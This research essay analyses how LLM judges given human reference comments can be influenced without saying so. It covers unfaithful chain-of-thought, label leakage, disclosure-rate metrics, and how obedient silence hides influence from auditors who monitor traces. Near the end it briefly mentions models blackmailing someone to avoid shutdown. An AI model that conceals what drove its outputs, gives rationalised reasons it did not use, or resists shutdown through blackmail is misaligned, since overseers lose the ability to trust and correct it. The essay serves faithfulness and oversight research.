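A judge that mentions the comment in its trace despite being told not to can be useful to an auditor. Its rationale is clean enough for readers or for training data, while its trace still contains "the comment says B invents a date". The auditor can see that the judge read the comment, whether it checked the claim against the document, and sometimes whether it changed its assessment afterwards. The trace suggests where to look for the cause of the verdict but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

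When the judge complies better, the auditor loses this evidence, though the comment can still influence the verdict. The loss could also look like an improvement. Suppose a comment decides 50 of every 100 verdicts for both an old judge and a new one, and each would mention the comment in every trace if nothing forbade it. Suppose also that the old judge complies at the rate of GPT-5.5 Thinking and the new one at the rate of GPT-6 Astra, although those rates come from other kinds of instruction. The old judge would then mention the comment in about 98 of 100 traces and the new one in about 39. An auditor who counted mentions might conclude that the new judge relies on human comments much less, even though both rely on them equally.

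For the same reason, an auditor can't compare two judges by how often their traces mention the comment without also knowing how well each judge obeys instructions about its trace. The auditor can avoid this problem by rerunning both judges without the comment, which in this example would change 50 verdicts for each.

Designers can keep some of the evidence by limiting the instruction to the explanation the judge returns. "Do not mention the comment in the explanation you return" covers the text that readers will see but not the trace. "Do not let the comment show anywhere in your reasoning" also covers the trace, which doesn't benefit readers who never see it. How much an instruction about the explanation also affects the trace is an open question, and the answer may differ between models. A researcher could test this by giving a judge the same comments under each wording and counting the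 mentions in the explanation and the trace.

The narrower wording helps only if someone can read the full trace. People who run an open-weight judge can store every trace with its verdict. Users who get only a summary that omits the comment can't tell whether the full trace mentioned it.

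## Training judges with human comments: writing reasons from them or checking reasons against them

A judge that never sees a human comment doesn't need to be told not to mention it. Many developers need such a judge because they have comments for only part of their data and will have none for the answers it grades later. They can still use their existing comments to train it. In the Mill Lane case, a developer could show a model the comment "B invents a date", have it write reasons for choosing A, and train a judge to imitate those reasons without seeing the comment. Ke and colleagues' rewritten critiques were training text of this kind. Alternatively, the judge could write its own reasons first, and the developer could use the comment to check whether they mention the invented date.

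### Telling the writer which answer is better

The simplest way for a developer to help the model that writes the reasons is to give it the right verdict. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* when training the DeepSeek-GRM judges. These judges write principles suited to the question, then a critique, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each answer.

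Training starts with examples for the judge to imitate. To collect them, Liu and colleagues had existing models judge each set of answers several times, and kept an output only if it gave its highest score to the answer that the preference data marked as best. They discarded the sets that a model judged correctly every time as too easy. The models almost never succeeded on the hardest sets, so these produced few examples. To get more, the researchers added the number of the best answer to the prompt, which they call hinted sampling.

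This hint is a gold label, and adding it weakens the filter. If an unhinted critique ends in the right verdict, that is weak evidence that its reasons were sound, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. A hinted critique can pass just by copying the number in the prompt. Liu and colleagues noticed that hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, but they don't report how often.

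They then trained versions of the 27-billion-parameter judge without one or both kinds of example. The scores are averages across several benchmarks for judges.

| Examples to imitate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hinted and unhinted | 68.8 |
| Unhinted only | 68.0 |
| Hinted only | 67.4 |
| Neither | 66.1 |

Both kinds of examples helped, and the unhinted ones helped slightly more. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts may explain the difference. But they sampled each set only once with the hint and several times without it, so the amount of data may have differed too. The benchmarks also score only verdicts, so the table can't show whether the hinted examples made the judge's reasons worse.

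In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the judge worked without the hint. It received a reward of 1 if it gave the right answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. This raised the full model from 68.8 to 69.9. A model that had skipped the examples rose from 66.1 to 68.7, almost matching the 68.8 of the model that had only imitated them. Reinforcement learning can therefore replace much of what the judge gains from critiques written to fit a label. However, the reward doesn't depend on the critique, so a judge that picked A in the Mill Lane case for being concise would get the same reward as one that caught the invented date.

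### Deleting the phrases that give the label away

A model that writes reasons from a known answer sometimes reveals that it was given the answer, with phrases like "this supports the given label". Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tried to remove such phrases from 252,507 rationales for answers to Chinese language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. A commercial model wrote the rationales with the correct label in its prompt, because human raters had preferred these to rationales written without it. The researchers searched for telltale keywords and had annotators delete the offending sentences or rewrite the argument. They found about 50 cases in a dataset of 10,000.

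That is only one in 200, but the model had been given the label in all 10,000 cases. The search counted only rationales that mentioned the label, and the label could have shaped many more. In one example from the same study, two questions both ask what "lily" means, and the researchers deliberately gave the model the wrong label, "unmatched". The model wrote that both questions had the same intent but that "certain specific contexts" might require a more precise expression, and concluded that they didn't match. A search for phrases about the given label would miss this rationale. The study's other filter would miss it too, because it removed only rationales whose final answer disagreed with the label.

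Among the student models trained on this collection, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on labels averaged 88.5 on five tasks, while one trained to write its reasons before the label averaged 80.0. The best method treated labels and reasons as separate things to learn, and averaged 88.8 when the model gave the label directly. To compare the quality of explanations, the researchers had models write them after the label, when the explanations could no longer affect it. A judge trained this way could improve at both verdicts and explanations without the two being connected. These weren't judging tasks, but the same problem may arise in judging, because a choice between A and B is also a short label.

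Earlier researchers who scored explanations also had trouble separating a reason from the answer it supports. They often scored an explanation by how much it helped another model guess the label. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such scores reward label leakage, where an explanation restates or paraphrases the label. On true-or-false questions, human-written explanations scored 0.14 on one older measure, while the bare sentence "The answer is True" scored 0.41.

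RORA tries to score only what remains once the leak is gone:

S(*E*) = I(*E* \ *L* → *Y* | *X*)

Here *X* is the question, *Y* is the label, *E* is the explanation and *L* is the part of *E* that leaks the label. The right-hand side measures how much the rest of the explanation helps a model that already has the question predict the label. The human explanations scored 0.115 and the bare statement scored 0.038.

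Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even with the leaking words masked, models could still use clues in the remaining text. In "the council did ___ close the pool", for example, the missing word is almost certainly "not", because a positive sentence would normally use "closed". RORA therefore has one model fill the gaps with wording suited to each possible label. It then trains another model on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on the parts that vary.

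A judge's rationale is allowed to state its verdict, so label leakage is a different fault from explicit leakage, in which the rationale refers to a hidden source. But deleting phrases is a weak remedy for both. If a developer removes "as the comment notes" from a Mill Lane rationale, the text may still start with the date and omit the petition, because the comment drew the writer's attention to the date.

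### Telling the writer not to reveal the answer

A developer could instead tell the model writing the reasons not to mention the human comments, and hope that it reasons more independently. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested a similar instruction on general requests. They gave a model a request and a finished answer, and asked it to write reasoning that could have led to the answer. One prompt was neutral, another told the model to reason step by step "but do not reveal the answer until the end", and a third used stronger wording that threatened the model. This is very close to the missing experiment on judges, since the reference (here, the finished answer) stays in the prompt while the instruction varies.

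Peng and colleagues measured three kinds of dependence on the answer. The first is how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. The second, which they call trajectory anchoring, is how much the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next token:

T = average over *t* of [H(next token | *Q*, *r*₍<ₜ₎) − H(next token | *Q*, *A*, *r*₍<ₜ₎)]

*Q* is the request, *A* is the answer, *r*₍<ₜ₎ is the reasoning written before position *t*, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A large difference means the answer makes the reasoning much more predictable. The third measure is how much the finished reasoning helps a model reproduce the answer. The table gives rescaled scores, where lower means less dependence.

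| Prompt | Shared words | Dependence while writing | Help in reproducing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction removed a few of the answer's words from the reasoning, but dependence while writing rose by five points. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling a person not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. They offer this as an analogy and didn't examine the model's internal workings. The result doesn't establish their explanation, because T is a difference and would also rise if the instruction made the reasoning harder to predict without the answer.

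Any increase was also hard for readers to see. Two other language models rated how much the reasoning in 500 examples appeared to be driven by the answer. With the instruction, the average rating given by Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 3.56 to 3.59, and the average given by GPT-5.4 fell from 4.48 to 4.38.

Peng and colleagues then trained four smaller models on reasoning from each prompt. The instruction mostly raised scores slightly on three benchmarks, but it lowered scores for multi-turn conversation in all four models. Qwen3 8B's score fell from 38.2 to 35.5, and to 33.0 with the stronger wording. On competition maths, the same model scored 70.0% before any training, 33.3% after training on reasoning from the neutral prompt, and 35.0% after training on reasoning written with the instruction. The training data contained little maths at that level, which accounts for some of the fall, but the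 instruction didn't prevent it.

The last row of the table shows their alternative. The model first writes an outline that names each step without giving its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then writes the reasoning from the outline. The model can still see the answer, but all three kinds of dependence fell. For the Mill Lane summaries, an outline might include "compare the dates with the document" but not which summary fails.

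### Hiding the answer from the writer

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-CoT*, went further and kept the reference answer out of the writer's prompt. Their tasks require a model to learn new rules or facts from a long document and apply them. A teacher model receives the document and the question and writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which has the reference answer and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, checks the result. If the attempt fails, the teacher receives one criterion it missed and tries again.

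The teachers produced 25,060 attempts. Jin and colleagues removed those of abnormal length, leaving 24,163, of which 21,297 passed the rubric. For each of 4,179 questions, they kept the attempt that best suited the student model. The table shows the share of tasks that two student models solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen3.5 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.06% | 3.04% |
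| Answers only | 9.32% | 4.25% |
| Reasoning written with the answer visible | 8.59% | 2.71% |
| Context-CoT | 12.85% | 7.57% |

Training on reasoning written with the answer visible left both students slightly worse than no training, while Context-CoT clearly helped both. The size of Qwen's gain is a little uncertain because the significance test gives 3.2 points (143 tasks gained and 83 lost out of 1,899), while the table gives 3.8.

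It is unclear how much of the benefit came from hiding the answer, because Context-CoT also differed in other ways. It made its teachers extract the relevant rules before reasoning, and it selected examples to suit the student. Jin and colleagues describe using several strong teachers for Context-CoT, while the reasoning written with the answer visible came from DeepSeek-R1 alone. When they removed the filtering stage, Qwen's score fell only to 11.07%, still well above the 8.59% for reasoning written with the answer visible.

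A developer could treat human comments in the same way. The teacher would first judge the two Mill Lane summaries without the comment. If it missed the date, the developer would give it a criterion such as "Does every date in each summary appear in the document?", which directs its attention without giving the verdict. A comment like "B sounds stiff" is harder to handle this way, because any useful criterion would have to convey the annotator's taste.

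### When the teacher is a better-informed copy

In the methods so far, the student imitates finished text, which a developer can inspect for leaks. On-policy self-distillation transfers the information less visibly. It uses two copies of the same model, as Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. The student sees a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also sees privileged information, such as a worked solution, but writes no text. It assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

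Apart from a cap on how much any one token can contribute, the quantity that training reduces is

L = (1/*N*) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | *x*, *y*\*, *ŷ*₍<ₙ₎) ‖ p_S(· | *x*, *ŷ*₍<ₙ₎) )

Here *x* is the problem, *y*\* is the privileged information, and *ŷ* is the student's attempt of *N* tokens. p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. Only the teacher is given *y*\*, so training moves the student's probabilities at every token slightly closer to those of a model that has seen the solution.

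Whether this harms the student seems to depend on what the teacher sees. Robert and Qader borrow a rule from robotics that privileged information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will have later, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. They consider the final answer the riskiest kind, followed by a worked solution. They rate plans and rubrics as safer and feedback about errors as among the safest, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

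Two of the experiments in their review directly compare kinds of information. In one, by Yu and colleagues, a student model scored 63.0 on the knowledge test C-Eval without privileged information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had hints for each step that didn't work the step out. The teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the result may not carry over to two copies of the same model.

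In the other, Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique that repeated the correct steps of the student's attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students scored 5.27 points higher when the teacher had this critique than when it had a reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions everywhere, even where the student was already right, while the critique changed them only at the errors.

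These experiments used maths and knowledge questions, so applying their results to judges is an inference. By the robotics rule, the comment "B invents a date" should be fairly safe, because a judge can find the problem in the document. "B sounds stiff" is riskier, because the student can at best learn what annotators tend to dislike. "A is clearly better" effectively states the final answer.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) question whether the privileged information contributes much. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on maths. The largest lasting gains came when a teacher in thinking mode, which writes a reasoning trace, supervised a student that did not write one. In this setting, students did better when their teacher saw only the problem than when it also had the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6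 at 8 billion. The difference for the smallest model was too small to be sure of.

They also tested a task close to a judge's job, in which the teacher read part of an attempt and decided whether it was correct so far. Even with the solution, it flagged only 13–26% of the attempts that contained an error, and the two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Some of the misses were replies that the scoring program couldn't read, but these made up at most about a fifth of all replies.

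This seems to conflict with the large improvement that Krumdick and colleagues found when they gave judges a human reference, but their judges compared a finished answer with a key, which doesn't require finding the step where a solution went wrong. Comments may help judges find errors more than solutions do, because a comment like "B invents a date" identifies the fault.

### What happens to "wait" and "maybe"

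Robert and Qader describe how a teacher that already has the answer gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to stop using them. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that models may then give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

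Training a model on reasoning without expressions of uncertainty can hurt its accuracy as well as its candour. For *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained five models, each on 800 of its own reasoning traces, generated with such expressions suppressed. All the traces reached correct answers, and the models generated them without privileged information. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80.0% to 43.3% and a 7-billion-parameter one from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three fell by the equivalent of two to four of the test's 30 questions. Robert and Qader note that chance differences between runs can reach 15 points on such tests, so only the two large drops are convincing.

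The Mill Lane summaries are hard to judge because B invents a date but covers the petition. A writer that has read the annotator's comment may not weigh that error against that strength, and a judge trained on its text could learn to sound sure of verdicts it would otherwise have found difficult. None of these studies tested for this effect in judges, but a developer could check for it by counting how often a judge hedges on close pairs before and after training.

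### Letting the judge write first

The other way to use human comments is to keep them out of the judge's prompt. The judge reads the question and the answers, writes its reasons and gives a verdict, and then a scoring program compares the reasons with the human comment. The verdict *V* and explanation *E* for a particular pair can't depend on that pair's reference comment *R*, because *R* isn't in the prompt, so the prompt doesn't need to tell the judge not to mention it. The comment affects only what the judge does afterwards, through training.

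Scoring the reasons is worthwhile because a correct verdict doesn't vouch for them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which describes a method called RM-NLHF, is the source of the earlier finding that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. If a developer uses only correct verdicts to reward a judge, the flawed critiques earn just as much as the good ones. R-Align, another method for training judges, uses the term spurious correctness for this fault. As a formula,

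spurious correctness = (correct verdicts with reasons that don't match the reference reasons) / (all correct verdicts)

When a Mill Lane judge picks A, the pick counts in both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction if the reason was that A is concise, but only in the denominator if the reason was the date.

Rationale Consistency measures agreement between a judge's reasons and human ones more directly. In its simplest form, such a measure is

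consistency = (human points that the judge also makes) / (all human points)

If annotators made four points about a pair and the judge made two of them, its consistency would be 50%. A judge could raise this simple score by listing every possible fault, so a developer would also need to check what share of the judge's own points are sound, as Kumar and colleagues did when they measured the precision of complaints.

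To train a judge with such a measure, a developer can combine it with the verdict. A simple reward would be

reward = [*ŵ* = *w*] × match(*C*, *H*)

The first term is 1 if the judge's preference *ŵ* agrees with the human preference *w*, and 0 otherwise. The second measures, from 0 to 1, how well the judge's critique *C* matches the human comment *H*. The concise-summary judge would score 0, and so would a judge that noticed the date but still picked B. If the developer added the two terms instead of multiplying them, a judge could get credit for a good-sounding critique with the wrong verdict.

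Matching a judge's reasons against a human comment can miss valid reasons, because annotators write briefly and inevitably leave out some true points. A judge that fairly criticizes A for omitting the petition gets no credit if the annotator wrote only about the date. At this scale, another language model will usually have to decide whether two differently worded points are the same. It should easily match "B gives a date that isn't in the document" to "B invents a date", but whether "B is rather formal" matches "B sounds stiff" is more debatable.

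What a judge learns from matching also depends on the comment. It can earn its reward for the invented date by learning to check dates, which will be useful on new documents. For a complaint that a message "lacks genuine empathy", it may only have to learn when annotators tend to write that phrase, without getting any better at recognising what prompted them to write it.

Comments are also scarce, so for most answer pairs a developer can score only the verdict.

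EnGRICH, the method by Li and colleagues, has a revision step that falls between writing from comments and checking against them. The revision prompt shows the judge rubric points but not which answer people preferred, so the judge has to work out what verdict the points imply. In hinted sampling, the judge instead receives the verdict and has to find the points. Depending on its wording, a rubric point can leave the choice open, as in "Check that each summary's dates appear in the document", or nearly give the verdict, as in "B invents a date". Because the judge has this help when it revises, only its first critique shows what it noticed unaided.

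### Good reasons that the judge did not use

A high score for agreement with human reasons doesn't make an explanation faithful. The score compares what the judge wrote with what a person wrote, but faithfulness depends on what produced the verdict. A judge could choose A because it is shorter, then cite the invented date because it has learned that such complaints earn rewards. Its reason would match the human comment, and its verdict would not count as spuriously correct, even though the verdict was based on length.

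Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigate a general form of this problem in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*. Their "decoupling hypothesis" is that models often give correct answers with fragile reasoning, which they construct after the fact and which plays no causal role in the prediction. Rewarding a judge for a correct verdict and matching reasons doesn't rule this out, because the judge can learn to produce the two separately. The student models in Shi, Bian and colleagues' study learned labels and reasons as separate tasks and scored well.

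The reward could even make explanations less faithful. Suppose a judge picks A because it is concise and says so. That explanation is faithful, but it earns no reward because it doesn't match the comment. Training might lead the judge to start checking dates, as the developer wants, or to keep choosing the shorter summary while replacing its honest reason with one that matches the comment. Either change would raise the measured consistency, but the second would also remove the evidence that the judge favours short summaries.

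Having the judge write its reasons before the verdict, or lock its evidence as Tapwal and colleagues did, allows the reasons to affect the verdict but doesn't guarantee that they do. A developer can test this more directly by correcting the fault that the judge cites. If "On 14 March" in Summary B becomes "On Tuesday", the complaint about the date no longer applies, and B is now both accurate and fuller. A judge that still picks A was probably not relying on the date. The developer could include such edited pairs in the training data and reward the judge for changing its verdict when the fault is gone. A judge that simply preferred shorter summaries would then lose reward on every edited pair like this one, even if its reasons closely matched the annotator's.

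## What a disclosure rate can show about faithfulness

Correcting a cited fault tests one reason at a time. Researchers who want a single figure for how faithful a model's explanations are usually compute a disclosure rate, the share of hint-following answers whose explanation credits the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines it as

D = Σᵢ [*u*ᵢ ≠ *h*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ and *E*ᵢ credits *h*ᵢ] / Σᵢ [*u*ᵢ ≠ *h*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ]

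For question *i*, *u* is the model's answer without the hint, *a* is its answer with the hint, *h* is the answer the hint suggests and *E* is the explanation given with *a*. A bracket equals 1 if everything in it is true and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the answers that switched to the hinted one, and the numerator counts those whose explanation discloses the switch.

A model that isn't candid can still get a perfect score. The same paper proves that a "removal wrapper", a program placed around a model, always scores 1. If the model's explanation doesn't credit the hint, the wrapper removes the hint from the prompt and the model returns to its unhinted answer, so the case drops out of both sums. This is a reasonable way to remove silent influence, but a judge that obeys an instruction not to mention comments never credits one, so the wrapper would remove every comment.

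A low disclosure rate is hard to interpret when the prompt forbids disclosure. The judge may leave out the comment because it is following the instruction, because the comment didn't influence it, or because it is giving a false account of its verdict. Counting only switched verdicts is meant to rule out the second possibility, but it doesn't fully do so because some verdicts switch by chance.

### The same influence with fewer disclosures

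The numbers in this table are invented. A judge compares 1,000 pairs of summaries, each with a human comment that favours summary A, and we assume for simplicity that no verdict changes by chance.

| | Without the order | With the order |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for A, no comment | 500 | 500 |
| Verdicts for A, with the comment | 750 | 750 |
| Verdicts that the comment changed | 250 | 250 |
| Changed verdicts that disclose the comment | 100 (40%) | 5 (2%) |
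| Changed verdicts that are silent about it | 150 | 245 |

The comments move verdicts by 25 points in both columns, and only the disclosure rate differs. The judge therefore still uses the comments when ordered not to mention them, although a researcher who took silence as a sign of independence might conclude that it had almost stopped. The table doesn't show whether the order made the judge far less faithful, though a researcher who looked only at the disclosure rate might conclude that it did.

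The table does show that silent influence became more common. The comments changed 15% of all verdicts without disclosure before the judge was told not to mention them, and 24.5% afterward. But the table doesn't show what the 245 silent rationales contain. Two judges with the same 2% disclosure rate could write different rationales. One might name the fault that decided each verdict and leave out only who found it, while the other might leave out the fault too and praise A's concision every time.

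The rate also leaves out cases where the judge credits a comment that didn't change its verdict. Suppose that, without the order, the judge also credits the comment in 40% of the 750 verdicts that the comment didn't change. A reader then couldn't use its disclosures to tell whether the comment mattered. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, dealt with this by also measuring precision, the share of a model's disclosures that come from answers the hint switched. They compared the results with those of a model that discloses at random, and the reasoning models did better for all but two kinds of hint.

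### Crossing the comment with the order

To separate the possible causes of silence, a researcher would have to vary the comment independently of the order not to mention it. For the Mill Lane summaries, the comment could take four forms, each tested with and without the order, which makes eight conditions.

| Comment | Wording | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Shows what the judge does unaided |
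| Uninformative | "I have read both summaries." | Shows the effect of having any comment |
| Correct | "B invents a date." | Adds a true reason to prefer A |
| Wrong | "B gets the cost of the repairs wrong." | Adds a false reason to prefer A |

Let P be the share of verdicts for A in a given condition. The influence of the comment's content is

without the order: P(correct, no order) − P(uninformative, no order)

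with the order: P(correct, order) − P(uninformative, order)

If the two differences are equal, the instruction not to mention the comment hasn't changed how much the comment influences the verdict, even if the disclosure rate has changed. If both are near zero, the judge doesn't mention the comment because there is nothing to disclose. If both are large, the researcher has to read the rationales. Points about the date that appear only with the correct comment suggest that the judge is using the comment and following the instruction not to mention it. If the verdict changes but the judge gives the same reasons it gives without the comment, such as concision, the explanation is probably unfaithful. Correcting the date in B would test this further.

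The uninformative comment should have little effect, because Brown and colleagues found that a note with a reviewer's name but no claim moved judges about as much as a meaningless note of the same length. They also found that a note in the system prompt or in a final user message had roughly twice the effect of one inserted partway through the judge's work, so the comment has to stay in the same place throughout. On four of their five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes asserting success. A full experiment should therefore include praise as well as criticism, and balance which answer the comments favour, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with their labels.

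The wrong comments show whether the judge is checking or deferring, but an experiment needs correct comments too. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) illustrates why. It studied training meant to stop models from following misleading hints. At every learning rate tested, the training reduced how often models followed helpful hints by at least as many points as it did for harmful ones. If the experiment had included only harmful hints, the models would have seemed to have learned to tell the two apart.

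In that paper, a correct hint and a wrong hint could point to different options, neither of which the model would have chosen unaided. A judge choosing between two summaries has only one option besides the one it would choose unaided, so both comments in the table favour A and differ only in whether the reason given is true.

The order can also act as a hint. "Do not mention the human comment" implies that a human found something worth saying, and perhaps that it is important enough to hide. A judge might look harder for faults, or suspect a test. It might also write shorter reasons, which would lower the disclosure rate even if it were just as willing to disclose. The uninformative comment helps because it gives the order something to refer to without favouring either summary. With no comment, the order refers to nothing, so a conditional wording ("If there is a human comment, do not mention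 it") would make more sense in all the conditions. The Mill Lane prompt also separately tells the judge to take the comment into account, and the researcher should keep that instruction constant too.

### Verdicts that would have changed anyway

Chua and Evans found that randomness and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt switched about 1–5% of answers, even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable. Their hints typically switched 10–30% of answers. At the lower end of that range, these effects could account for a sizable share of the switches.

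Chance switches are a worse problem with judges. When a model picks from four options, a chance switch often lands on an option that the hint didn't suggest, and the experimenter can discard it. When a comment favors A, a judge that first chose B can only switch to A, unless it declares a tie, so nearly every chance switch looks like an effect of the comment.

Chance switches also lower the disclosure rate, because in those cases the judge has no influence to disclose. Suppose 50 of the 250 switches in the invented example would have happened on a rerun without the comment. The 100 disclosures would then come from 200 influenced verdicts, and the real disclosure rate without the order would be 50%, not 40%.

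Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, which is too few runs to estimate how many answers switched by chance and subtract them. The hints moved between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model, so chance probably didn't affect the overall results much. It could matter more for a judge shown a mild comment.

The remedy is to run each pair many times with and without the comment. If a judge picks A in 6 of 20 runs without the comment and in 16 of 20 with it, the comment accounts for about 10 of those 16. We can't tell which 10, so the disclosure rate has to apply to the group, not to single runs. The study of looped models made a similar correction.

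It also helps to choose cases where the hint could plausibly determine the answer. Gema and colleagues counted a response only if the same model, given the same scenario and random seed without the hint, had taken no firm position. For a judge, this would mean favouring close pairs, where its verdicts are split before it sees any comment.

### The objection that silence is not unfaithfulness

Even with these controls, the experiment measures whether the judge reports the comment, which Zaman and Srivastava argue is different from faithfulness. A model's computation is spread across many components working at once, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave something out. If it leaves out the hint but is accurate about the rest, they would call it incomplete rather than unfaithful. They see the disclosure rate as a useful measure of reporting that researchers have mistaken for a measure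 of faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from three datasets with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, a data tag containing the answer, or black squares marking the suggested option. For about 80% or more of the switched answers, the model's reasoning didn't disclose the hint. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that didn't disclose it.

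The first, Filler Tokens, replaces all the reasoning with three dots. A case passes if the answer changes, which shows that the reasoning was contributing to it. More than 20% of the silent cases passed in many settings, and about 60% did for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares on one dataset. But with the data tag, only 1 of 471 cases passed for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on one dataset, and none of 188 passed on another.

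The second test, known as FUR, trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without written reasoning. An explanation passes if forgetting any one step changes that answer. Llama 3.2 3B's explanations passed in more than half the cases for every dataset and hint, but Gemma 3 4B's passed in only 25 of 191 cases on one dataset with the professor's opinion as the hint. The test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which can leave very little data. One of Llama 3 8B's high pass rates (25 of 28) is based on only 28 of 318 silent cases.

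They also asked whether models would disclose the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 responses per question and computed

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

where *n* is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that disclose the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. This estimates the chance that at least one of *k* explanations discloses the hint. With the professor's opinion, Gemma's figure was close to 0.9 for 16 explanations, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the other hints, extra attempts made little difference to the small models.

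Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. This evidence is weak because the measure rises with *k* whenever a model discloses at all. A model that disclosed the hint 13% of the time on every question would reach 0.89 with 16 attempts. The flat curves for the other hints could mean that the models almost never disclosed them. Also, a person who reads a judge's rationale sees only one attempt.

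Their last test is more informative. It uses causal mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through the reasoning:

direct effect = E[p(*x*ₕ, *c*) − p(*x*, *c*)]

indirect effect = E[p(*x*, *c*ₕ) − p(*x*, *c*)]

Here *x* is the question, *x*ₕ is the same question with the hint, *c* and *c*ₕ are the reasoning the model wrote for each, and p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. To measure the indirect effect, the researchers removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written with the hint present. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three datasets, even though it never disclosed the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for the data tag and smaller for the black squares.

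So silent reasoning can influence an answer, and isn't always made up after the decision. But reasoning can influence an answer without accurately explaining it, because a bad argument for the hinted option will also push a model towards that option. Some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples contain bad arguments, such as hinted reasoning that treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to be kept clear. Similarly, if a judge writes "A is more concise" because a comment has inclined it towards A, that sentence might help settle the verdict and still be a misleading explanation.

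I​n my reading of their results, the objection defeats the inference from silence to falsehood, but doesn't establish that silent explanations are faithful.

The first point is especially strong for judges told not to mention the reference comments, because the instruction itself explains the omission, however the judge reached its verdict.

Other tests of faithfulness have problems too. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) took problems that a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. A standard faithfulness metric should have rated this reasoning less faithful than reasoning from problems the model had solved unaided, but for both models tested, it tended to do the opposite. The two sets of reasoning came from different problems, so difficulty may explain part of the reversal. Still,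 a researcher can't simply replace the disclosure rate with another score and trust the result.

### Where a hint takes effect

If a comment influences a judge without appearing in its stated reasons, it would help to know where in its reasoning the influence enters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this by rerunning a model from different points in its reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the suggestion made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each picked a reasoning trace that reached that answer without mentioning the suggestion.

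Macar and colleagues then cut each trace off after its first sentence, its second, and so on. They attached each piece to a prompt that didn't contain the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The longer the piece, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint affects many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint.

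This supports part of Zaman and Srivastava's case, since a model nudged in this way doesn't defer at any single point that it could report. But readers may miss the bias, because each sentence can look reasonable and the bias lies in which sentences the model wrote. A judge told that B invents a date might check B's other details more closely and A's less closely, and no line of its rationale would show this.

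A researcher could run the same procedure on a judge that writes its reasons first. They would take the opening sentences of a rationale the judge wrote with the comment in its prompt, and add them to a prompt without the comment. If the judge switches to A once the text includes the claim that B's date isn't in the document, the stated reason is persuasive by itself. If the judge still chooses B with the whole rationale in the prompt, the comment must have been influencing the verdict directly.

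Macar and colleagues also give a reason not to take stated motives at face value. In a scenario where models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation had very little effect on whether the model went through with the blackmail. A judge could likewise write "as the comment notes" about a comment that had no effect on its verdict.

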